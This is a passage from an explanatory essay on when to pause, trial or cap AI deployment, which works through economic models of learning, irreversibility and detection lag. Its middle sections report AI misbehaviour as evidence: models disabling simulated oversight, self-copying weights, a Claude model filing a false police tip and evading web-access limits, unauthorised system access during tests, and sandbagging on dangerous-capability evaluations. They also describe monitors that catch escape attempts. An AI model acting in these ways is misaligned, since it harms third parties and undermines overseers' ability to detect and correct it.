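Here N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of those outputs, and r is the discount rate. A disaster would do damage equal to D times the new technology's output. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its hazard rate, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value of what the sector loses if it cannot switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

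Sectors with the least potential for damage switch first. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because the damage worth risking for a given gain is roughly proportional to 1/μ. A fall in μ from 20 to 10 percent about doubles the tolerable damage, and so does a fall from 4 to 2 percent. The second fall is much smaller, but it allows many more sectors to switch.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 4 percent discount rate, 2 percent growth for the old technology and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times output, and the two technologies start out equally productive. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

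| Share of sectors using the new technology | If it grows by 2.6% a year | If it grows by 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sectors | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology enters its first sectors sooner because it overtakes the old one sooner, but after that it should spread more slowly. Waiting another year forgoes one year's gain in a sector, while being trapped brings damage in every later year, and that damage grows with the technology. A loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth therefore increases the loss from being trapped far more than the loss from waiting. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best amount of adoption falls to zero.

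The size of this effect depends heavily on the chosen numbers, since 3.8 percent is just below the 4 percent discount rate. Its direction depends on the assumption that damage rises in proportion to productivity and is at least as large as the output. If damage in some sectors were smaller than the benefit, faster growth could justify faster adoption there.

The more important assumption in this model is that the disaster becomes apparent on the same date whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. A society that doesn't adopt it therefore learns just as much, at no risk. Acemoglu and Lensman call this mostly a simplification, but not an unreasonable one, because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They add that early adoption might in practice raise the risks or speed up learning, and they leave that question to later work.

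### When use brings the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, took up that question with a two-period model. Society chooses what share x of possible AI uses to adopt in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm shows itself before the second period equals x. If p is the initial probability of harm and the first period is quiet, the probability falls to

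p(1 − x)/(1 − px)

If the initial probability that the technology is harmful is 20 percent, a period with no detected harm lowers it to 11 percent when society has adopted half of the possible uses, and to zero when it has adopted them all. If society has adopted none, the probability stays at 20 percent however long it waits. Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the chance of detecting harm does not depend on use.

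An invented example shows the difference. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The discount factor is 0.9, and a laboratory would detect a harmful technology half the time. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period. Some formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors, so the table's figures were calculated directly from its assumptions.

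| Source of learning | Can society reverse adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 69% | 42% |
| Laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

If society can't learn from using AI, it should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. At 28 percent, adopting everything for one period loses 0.12 on average. A pause would avoid that loss, but society would learn nothing by waiting. By adopting, society learns whether AI is harmful, and if it can reverse adoption, the 72 percent chance of carrying on safely is worth 0.65 today. Adopting AI to learn remains worthwhile up to a 39 percent chance of harm.

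Irreversibility restores a reason for caution. At 20 percent, a society that learns from use should hold back about a third of the possible uses, so that it can still keep the technology out of them if the news is bad. At 28 percent, it should adopt 42 percent of the uses, although it would adopt none if it expected to learn nothing. Gans therefore finds that learning by doing slows the optimist and leads the moderate pessimist to try some uses. Above about 29 percent in this example, the pessimist should adopt nothing.

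The source of the evidence matters to the optimist too. If the chance of harm is 20 percent and adoption is irreversible, the best first step is 69 percent adoption when the evidence comes from using the technology, and no adoption when it comes from the laboratory. Two people who agree on the benefits, the damage and the odds can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect the evidence to come from different places.

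In this model, a mistake in the first period does limited damage, and society can still use what it has learned. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and sets aside catastrophes from more general AI. The reasoning would fail for a harm that left nobody able to respond. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, makes this point about machine learning by trial and error, which assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. A self-driving car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Plaut's algorithm experiments only when an error is guaranteed not to be catastrophic, and otherwise does nothing.

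Gans also assumes a single planner. In practice, countries learn from each other's adoption, so each has some reason to let the others go first, and together they may experiment too little. If adoption is reversible, better protection against harm also weakens the case for rushing adoption to discover harms early, because it reduces the damage a harmful technology would do.

### Trials of limited size

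In Gans's model, the chance of learning rises in proportion to use, so society must adopt the technology widely to learn much about it. But if the first few thousand users reveal most of what there is to know, society can learn from a small trial without exposing everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) work out how large such a trial should be.

If the expected harm of a new AI system is smaller than its benefit, the regulator should release it to everyone at once. Otherwise the regulator should allow a trial with n users and then approve the system or withdraw it. The chance that the trial produces useful information is (n/κ)ᵃ, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, so early users teach more than later ones. The best trial size is

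n = κ × (aΛP/κ)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of κ. P is the population, and Λ (lambda) compares the expected later gain per person from an informed decision with the expected loss from each extra trial user. The regulator adds users until one more would do as much expected harm as the extra chance of learning is worth.

Suppose a country has one million people, with a = ½ and Λ = 0.1. If 100,000 users would guarantee an answer, the best trial has 25,000 users and a 50 percent chance of producing one. If only universal use would guarantee an answer, the best trial has 2,500 users and a 5 percent chance. The regulator should run a smaller trial here when small trials are less informative, because each user adds the same expected harm but less information. If the trial produces no information, she keeps the system off the market.

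Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes cannot reliably produce the same result. Developers tend to be more optimistic than the public about harm, so a tax charged after damage occurs deters them too little. A tax on expected damage would have to correct for each developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The regulator does not need to know what a developer believes if she first limits the number of users and then decides on release. Financial regulators already work this way. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

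A company deciding whether to adopt AI can use trials in the same way. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers a company that can pay the full cost of deployment now, wait, or pay a smaller amount for a pilot. If it waits, it sees how far the technology advances but learns nothing about how well AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot provides that information and leaves the decision about full deployment open.

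Two assumptions make trials attractive in the regulator's case. First, withdrawing the system must end its effects completely, which would not happen if the trial published a model's weights. Second, the harm seen in the trial must be a reasonable estimate of later harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that short-run effects differ from long-run ones only by random errors that average zero, and that the harm each person suffers from other people's use is proportional to the number of users. A regulator who observes this harm when 1 percent of the population uses the system can then multiply it by 100 to estimate the harm if everyone used it.

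### A speed limit on scaling

The evidence discussed so far has been public, but a developer usually knows more about its own technology than the regulator does and may not want to share that knowledge. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that learns privately as it develops a technology, and a regulator who does not know what the developer will find out. They look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome, whatever the developer learns. That rule is a fixed fee and a hard limit on development, with no extra charge for approaching the limit. If the regulator also learns, she should revise the limit.

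The limit protects against what they call "weak optimism". If the possible harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic from engineered organisms, the developer grows steadily more confident as long as no disaster occurs. It may stay just confident enough to continue at every stage, even though the regulator would have stopped on the same evidence. A tax that rises steadily with development does not prevent this, and the regulator's losses can be unlimited.

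In that basic model, the developer learns only by developing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by waiting and learning by using the technology. The developer chooses the scale of the technology in each period and can never reduce it. Information increases with scale and with time, and the effect of one can depend on the other, since a side effect might become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for some years. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale increases the resulting gain or loss to society. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it ignores part of the harm or takes a disproportionate share of the gains.

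The regulator first works out what she would do if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. This gives her a maximum scale for each date, which depends on what she has learned by then. She lets the developer choose any scale up to that maximum. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, and prove that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case outcome.

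The proof has two parts. The first shows that no rule can guarantee the regulator a better outcome than controlling the technology directly, because the developer might know nothing that she does not. The second, which is harder, shows that the developer's private knowledge never makes the outcome worse than it would be under direct control. A developer stays below the cap because it has bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since it is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back would also be strong enough for society.

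A one-period example shows why this works. For each unit of scale, society gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 3 if it is harmful. The developer counts only half the loss. With a 20 percent chance of harm and a cap of 10 units, society gains 2 on average if the developer scales up to the cap. Society would want to stop once the chance of harm passed 25 percent, but the developer would continue until it passed 40 percent.

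Suppose the developer will privately learn that the chance of harm is either 10 or 70 percent. It stops if the chance is 70 percent, which spares society an expected loss of 18 and raises society's average gain from 2 to 5. If it will instead learn that the chance is either zero or 35 percent, it expands to the cap in both cases. Society would prefer that it stop at 35 percent, but the average gain is still 2. Private information can therefore raise society's average gain or leave it unchanged. Without the cap, a developer that learned the chance was 35 percent would keep expanding, and society's expected loss would grow with every unit.

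A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to replace it later, whatever happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee across both what the developer might learn and what it might want. Any other rule with that guarantee has the same caps but adds payments or charges below them. Some of these rules reward the developer for moving closer to the cap. While the developer was still below the cap, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward, because the developer would then be more willing to stop on bad news. The speed limit has no such rewards to cancel. The proof assumes a finite number of possible scales.

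To work out the caps, the regulator must know how much society would gain or lose at each scale, how likely harm is at the start, and what kinds of evidence she can expect at each scale and date. She does not need to know what the developer has learned or exactly how it weighs gains against harms. She must also be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Finally, she must be right that the developer is the less cautious party, because a developer with other motives might stop when society would want it to continue.

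These requirements are hard to meet for AI. A regulator can measure the computing power used to train a model, or count its users, but neither measures how much harm the model could do. The theorem gives the form of the rule but not its level. A cap could be so high that it never binds or so low that it stops nearly everything, depending on beliefs about which experts disagree. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

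Slower scaling can also give people time to make a technology safer, and the speed limit remains the best rule when it does. But safety research may itself involve learning by doing, if researchers can do better work on stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should schedule an extra period of safety research. Research done early protects more of the later development, but some of it may no longer apply to more advanced models. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results keep their value, the developer should do it first. Postponing it pays only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early results would have gone out of date. Even then, the developer has to go without protection in the meantime, and the later pause takes place with a more dangerous model. (A later section takes up how long such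 a delay should last.)

### Whether small-scale use reveals large-scale danger

The models lead to different advice mainly because they relate evidence to the scale of use differently. A small trial is enough if a few users' experience shows what many would experience. If evidence grows only with use, society has to expand use to learn, and a cap that rises with the evidence limits the risk at each stage. If research can find the danger without deployment, there is little reason to expand before the results are in.

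Some AI failures are rare enough that a small trial would almost certainly miss them. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10 million requests. A trial with 100,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of showing the problem, while a service that handles a billion requests will produce it about 100 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to narrow the gap between what a small test reveals and what wide use reveals. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they can forecast what a much larger number would bring out. They could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had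 tested. For failures of this kind, a small test can reveal much of the danger of wide use.

The method extrapolates from one request to many similar ones and would not detect harms that arise from how people and institutions adapt to a technology. Gans gives the example of education, where generative AI makes it harder to assess students and may discourage them at first, but could give them new ways to learn in the long run. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. A laboratory cannot reproduce such effects, and a trial in a few schools may not either, because employers and universities will not change what they expect of students for so few schools.

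A trial that finds no harm is reassuring only to the extent that it could have detected harm. If a system has a 20 percent chance of being harmful and the trial would expose half of all harmful systems, finding no harm lowers the chance to 11 percent. If the trial would expose only one in a hundred, the chance is still 19.8 percent. A regulator who relaxed a cap after each trial of the second kind would be treating the passage of time as evidence of safety, since each trial adds almost none.

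A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights can run a trial by offering the model as an online service, which it can change or withdraw. The trial will show how people try to misuse the service, but not what they could do with their own copies after retraining them to remove the safeguards. A year with few problems online is therefore weaker evidence about the safety of publication than about the safety of continuing the service. The company can learn some of what the trial misses by retraining a copy itself and testing what the copy can do, while keeping the original weights private.

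## Whether evidence arrives before the point of no return

A company can retrain a copy of its model to learn what others could do with it, but this is useful only if the company finds out before it publishes the weights. More generally, evidence has to arrive before the point of no return, after which intervention can no longer prevent or reverse the harm.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, they write, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. The review drew on more than 100 experts and covers research published before December 2025. It makes no policy recommendations, so it does not try to settle which error is worse.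 The answer depends on the harm, because some harms leave much more time to respond than others.

### Three speeds

People may call an AI harm fast because it starts soon after a system's release, grows quickly once it has started, or soon becomes impossible to undo. The same harm can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another.

A wave of AI-written spam might begin within days of a model's release and double every week, but the provider could still stop most of it by closing accounts. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible almost at once, but misuse may not begin until months later, when someone has retrained the model. A hospital's dependence on AI might start early and grow slowly for years, without anyone being able to say when it became permanent.

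The deadline for acting depends only on the last speed, how soon the harm can no longer be undone. A regulator can wait to see how bad the spam gets, though people have to put up with the nuisance in the meantime. But she has to decide about the weights before they are published, when there is no harm to observe. How fast a harm starts and grows still matters, because it affects how soon anyone notices the harm. Waiting is most dangerous when a harm starts late or grows unnoticed but becomes permanent early.

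### Which AI harms could be irreversible

The clearest case is the release of model weights, although how much harm the copies will do is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will appear less than a year later in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

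Theft of a model's weights would have the same effect without the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some of the remedies, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years, so a government that started on them only after the first confirmed theft would be too late to protect the models already at risk.

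More gravely, AI systems could escape their operators' control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, so irreversibility is part of the definition. A system that could copy itself to new computers and evade attempts to shut it down might prevent people from correcting the original mistake. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find loss of control itself implausible.

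The evidence so far concerns separate abilities that such a system would need. In experiments, models instructed to reach a goal no matter what have disabled simulated oversight. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. That conclusion goes out of date quickly, because they also reported that the length of task AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months.

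Deaths are irreversible, so the uncertainty about mass casualties is over how much AI would add to the risk. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is still hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would stop someone who had the instructions. The most conclusive evidence would be an attack, and that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

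There is some direct evidence of harm from dependence on AI, but little evidence that the harm is permanent. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after AI support arrived. The doctors might recover the skill with practice. The loss would be harder to reverse if a hospital had stopped training people to do the work, but there are few long-term studies that could show when this happens.

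Entrenched power is the least documented case. The argument is that a government or company controlling the most capable systems could use them to defeat any attempt to take that control away. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, already underpin applications in health care, finance and education. This is evidence of concentration, but concentrated markets have often broken up.

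### How long detection takes

Detection lag is the time between an event and when someone who could respond learns of it. Several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long this lag can be for AI.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip about a real case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip went to spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to tell the police. The police criticised the company for taking two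 months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes other cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, so they are evidence of slow detection, not of irreversible harm. Any cases that remain undiscovered have longer detection lags, so the average lag among known cases probably understates the true average.

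An earlier incident took longer to find. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three such incidents but left out the set of transcripts containing this one. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

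In both the January incident and the police case, a record existed from the first day, and the delay came because nobody looked at it. A company can shorten that delay much more easily than it can speed up research into, for example, the long-term effects of chatbots on children. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it recognises such behaviour, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so there is almost no delay. The monitor might not have caught the false tip, because that model was supposed to be using the web.

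Frequent misbehaviour is easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90 percent chance of showing the problem at least once.

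That calculation assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from use, and that some score lower on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would restrict their release. If so, the first reliable evidence may come only after release, when less time is left to act on it.

### The race between evidence and the deadline

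An invented calculation, not taken from any published model, shows how these times combine. Suppose that a danger may or may not be real. If it is, evidence of it arrives at a rate of a per day, so the average wait for evidence is 1/a days. The point of no return arrives independently at a rate of m per day, or after 1/m days on average. Once the evidence is in, a response takes L days. The chance of responding in time is then

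q = [a / (a + m)] × exp(−mL)

The fraction a/(a + m) is the chance that the evidence arrives before the point of no return. If it does, the factor exp(−mL) is the chance that the response is also complete before that point.

Suppose the evidence takes 30 days on average to arrive and the response takes 14 days. If the point of no return is 60 days away on average, the evidence comes first two-thirds of the time, and q, the probability that the response is finished in time, is 0.53. If the point of no return is only three days away on average, q is about 0.001.

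Now let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the loss if nobody stops it in time, and C the cost of intervening, which nobody can recover. Intervening in time prevents the whole loss, whether it happens now or after the evidence arrives. Someone who acts now pays C for certain. Someone who waits pays C only if the danger is real and she responds in time, and loses D if it is real and she does not. Her expected cost is p[qC + (1 − q)D], so acting now is better when

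C/D < p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With p = 5 percent, D = 1,000 and C = 40, waiting costs 25 on average in the slow case and 50 in the fast one. Acting now costs 40 in both, so she should wait in the slow case and act now in the fast one.

In both cases, waiting saves her 38 on average, because there is a 95 percent chance that the danger is not real and she keeps the 40. This follows Bernanke's bad news principle, since the saving comes only from the outcome in which she would regret having intervened. But waiting also risks acting too late, and the expected loss from that is 23 in the slow case and 48 in the fast one.

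The rule from the two-period model gives the same answer. Compared with never intervening, intervening now has a net present value (NPV) of pD − C, or 10. The option to wait for evidence and then respond, which combines quasi-option value and simple option value, is worth pq(D − C). In the slow case this is 25, more than the NPV of intervening now, so she should wait. In the fast case it is only 0.04, so she should intervene now. As q approaches zero, the option to wait loses its value, and she should intervene now only if C is less than pD. If intervening cost 60 instead of 40, she should not intervene now even in the fast case, because the expected loss is only 50.

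The table varies the three times and keeps the other figures the same.

| Average days to evidence | Average days to point of no return | Days to respond | Chance of responding in time | Highest cost worth paying now | Better choice if intervening costs 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 60 | 14 | 0.53 | 24 | Wait |
| 30 | 3 | 14 | 0.001 | 50 | Act now |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 46 | Act now |
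| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 24 | Wait |
| 210 | 60 | 14 | 0.18 | 42 | Act now |

In the fast case, an instant response is not enough on its own, because the evidence usually comes too late. Cutting both the wait for evidence and the response time to one day makes waiting the better choice again. The last row uses a detection lag of seven months, roughly that of the January incident. If that lag were typical, acting now would be better even with a point of no return 60 days away.

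The same figures show how much preparation is worth. In the slow case, cutting the response from 14 days to two lowers the expected loss from waiting from about 25 to 19, so the faster response is worth up to about 6 to her. Halving the average wait for evidence is worth about 5. In the fast case, neither improvement is worth anything by itself, because she should act now with or without it. A temporary restriction that pushed back the point of no return would also raise q.

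The calculation assumes that the evidence is conclusive, with no false alarms, and that its arrival is independent of the deadline. If faster harms also leave clearer traces, the two are not independent, and q will be higher than the formula gives. The constant rate m also means that the expected time left before the deadline does not shrink as time passes. A scheduled release of model weights, by contrast, has a fixed deadline, so the regulator can wait until L days before it and still have time to respond.

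### When the harm may already be under way

Someone who waits for evidence may pass the point of no return without noticing. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a catastrophe that begins unseen. Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which would melt dramatically faster above some level of warming. The ice responds so slowly that nobody knows whether the climate passed that level in the 1970s or will reach it in the near future.

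In their model, a planner controls a quantity such as the stock of greenhouse gas. If it exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which then arrives after a random delay. She cannot see the trigger, only the catastrophe itself. At any quiet moment there is therefore some probability that her past steps have already triggered it. Liski and Salanié call this probability the "legacy of the past". For a single step taken t years ago, it is

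π = F exp(−λt) / [1 − F + F exp(−λt)]

where F is the original probability that the step crossed the threshold and 1/λ is the average delay in years.

Suppose a developer greatly expands the use of an AI system, with a 10 percent chance of triggering a disaster that would take two years on average to appear. After one year without a disaster, the legacy (the chance that one has been triggered but has not yet appeared) is 6.3 percent, and after four years it is 1.5 percent. If the developer had instead expanded in four equal yearly steps, the legacy a year after the last step would be 3.6 percent. Two systems of the same size can therefore carry different risks even if neither has had a disaster, because a more recent expansion has had less time to show its effects.

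Earlier models mostly avoided this problem by assumption. According to Liski and Salanié, in one group of models the catastrophe is inevitable, so the planner learns nothing from quiet years and concentrates on delaying it or limiting the damage. In another, the catastrophe strikes as soon as the threshold is crossed, so any level that society has already reached without disaster is permanently safe. Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption differs from both because quiet years lower the probability of a disaster, but adopting the technology cannot trigger one.

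Once the planner allows for a delay, a higher legacy can make her more cautious or less. If she knew that nothing had gone wrong yet, she would worry that the next step might trigger the catastrophe. If she knew that it was already on its way, she would worry only about how much worse the next step would make it. When cutting back would do little to limit the damage, she should stop expanding at the point where

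gain from one more unit = [λ/(λ + r)] × [(1 − π)hD + πD′]

Here h is the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold if no earlier one has, D is the damage from the catastrophe, and D′ is how much each extra unit adds to that damage. The fraction λ/(λ + r) discounts the damage at rate r for its delay. A higher π puts more weight on D′ and less on hD. In this case D′ is smaller than hD, so a planner who thinks the catastrophe has probably begun should expand further and collect the benefits before the damage arrives.

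Liski and Salanié apply this to a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions, in which every ton brings the same benefit. If cutting emissions would not reduce the damage enough to justify the cut, the planner should emit as fast as possible until a certain date and then stop. A higher initial legacy postpones that date. Above a critical legacy, the planner should never stop, even though this makes the catastrophe certain.

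The advice reverses if cutting back would greatly reduce the damage. A high legacy then calls for an immediate cut, and the higher the legacy, the longer the cut lasts. If no catastrophe comes, the planner grows more confident that none is coming and gradually returns to the earlier level. In the pandemic example, she imposes a full lockdown, then relaxes it and lets infections rise again. The cut was still the right choice even if no catastrophe was coming.

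Liski and Salanié suggest that such beliefs about the past could explain why similar countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, and Sweden chose relatively lenient rules. Finland and Norway imposed strict measures early, as if they could still prevent the worst. The model is consistent with both choices, but that does not show that these beliefs caused the difference.

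People make the fatalistic argument about AI when they claim that a dangerous ability is already public, so another release does no harm. In the model, this argument works only if holding back would no longer limit the damage much. That may be true of an AI model no more capable than those already available. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar test, based on how much a release adds to the existing risk, but warn that many small additions can become a large one. The opposite advice is more plausible for a hospital that fears it already depends too much on AI. It can keep training staff while it waits to find out, which will limit the damage if the AI system fails.

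In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner gets no warning between the trigger and the catastrophe, so she can learn only from the fact that nothing has happened so far. Real incidents usually leave some traces, as the test transcripts did, so looking for them has a value that the model leaves out.

### Slow learning about the climate

The chance of responding in time depends on the relative lengths of the three periods, not their absolute lengths. If the slow case above took years instead of days, with 30 years for the evidence, 60 for the point of no return and 14 for the response, q would still be 0.53. Climate change unfolds over roughly that timescale. Liski and Salanié cite a 2007 argument by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker that delays in the climate's feedbacks will keep people from learning the true nature of the problem for decades. This is one reason Liski and Salanié object to models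 in which the planner learns at once whether a step was safe.

Random variation also slows learning. In a hypothetical example, two theories of the climate differ by 0.01 degrees of warming a year, while chance moves the temperature by about 0.1 degrees from year to year. Researchers would need about 17 years of data for the difference in trend to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a signal from noise. They would need eight times as many independent measurements each year to halve that time.

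If the theories differed by 0.02 degrees a year, the wait for evidence would fall from 17 years to about 11. But the extra warming would reach any given level in half the time, so the time before the deadline would shrink proportionally more than the wait. The same arithmetic applies to an AI harm that appears as a gradual trend in noisy data, such as a decline in students' test scores. If the trend were eight times as steep, the evidence would arrive in a quarter of the time, but the harm would reach a fixed point of no return in an eighth of the time.

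## Temporary restrictions and the cost of acting too early

Someone who fears that evidence will come too late can restrict an AI system or activity temporarily instead of waiting or intervening permanently. She can lift the restriction once evidence shows it to be unnecessary. The restriction delays the point at which harm becomes irreversible while the evidence comes in, but it has drawbacks, and some of them last after it ends.

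### What a restriction is worth

In the example from the previous section, the danger had a 5 percent chance of being real and would do damage of 1,000, while intervening permanently cost 40. Suppose the decision-maker can instead restrict the activity until she knows the truth, at an unrecoverable cost of h. If the danger proves real, she then intervenes permanently and pays the 40 as well. Since this has a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected cost of starting with the restriction is h + 2.

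The average loss from waiting is about 25 in the slow case, where the point of no return is 60 days away, and 50 in the fast case, where it is three days away. The loss from intervening permanently is 40 in both cases. The temporary restriction is the best of the three options if h is below about 23 in the slow case or 38 in the fast case.

In general, the restriction beats waiting when

h < p(1 − q)(D − C)

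and beats intervening for good when

h < (1 − p)C

where q is again the chance of responding in time. Compared with waiting, the restriction prevents the damage in cases where she would have responded too late. Compared with intervening for good, it saves the permanent cost in the likely event that the danger isn't real.

All this assumes that the restriction works, that the evidence arrives while it lasts, and that somebody lifts it if it proves unnecessary. The table gives the highest h at which the restriction is still worthwhile when those assumptions fail.

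| Circumstances | Slow case | Fast case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three assumptions hold | 23 | 38 |
| The restriction fails one time in five | 18 | 28 |
| An unnecessary restriction stays for good one time in five | 15 | 30 |
| Both of these problems | 11 | 21 |
| Evidence comes only from the restricted activity | Nothing | Nothing |

If a restriction fails, she ends up where she would have been had she waited. If it stays in place when it isn't needed, society loses a further 40, as with any other permanent intervention. If an unnecessary restriction were as likely to stay as to end, the limit in the slow case would fall below 4.

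The last row describes the problem of learning by doing. If people can learn about a system only by using it, she loses h under a complete halt and faces the same choice afterwards. A partial restriction, such as a small trial or the adaptive speed limit described earlier, avoids this because it lets people gather some evidence.

The table also assumes that evidence will show whether the system is dangerous or harmless. In the original example, only a real danger produced evidence, so she would have to decide how long to wait without any before lifting the restriction. Suppose the restriction costs 0.32 a day in the fast case. She should lift it after about 50 days without evidence of danger, when the probability of danger has fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent. Another day of restriction would then have a 1-in-3,000 chance of revealing a danger and saving 960, an expected benefit of 0.32,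 which equals its cost. The plan costs about 27 on average, much less than intervening permanently, but it includes a chance of almost 1 percent that she lifts the restriction on a dangerous system.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

The best-documented false alarm of this kind comes from public health. In February 1976, laboratories identified a flu virus from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, as similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. It had infected more than 200 recruits, and *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, from the CDC, the federal disease-control agency, records one death. Two of the officials who ran the vaccination programme, Sencer (then CDC director) and Millar, describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006).

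The government had little time to decide. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not resume for several months. The CDC recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and offering it to everyone, arguing that the government could bear unnecessary spending more easily than unnecessary deaths.

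One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. That would have kept more options open, since only production had an immediate deadline. But officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The campaign's pace gives some support to this view. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed most of a year to reach every American.

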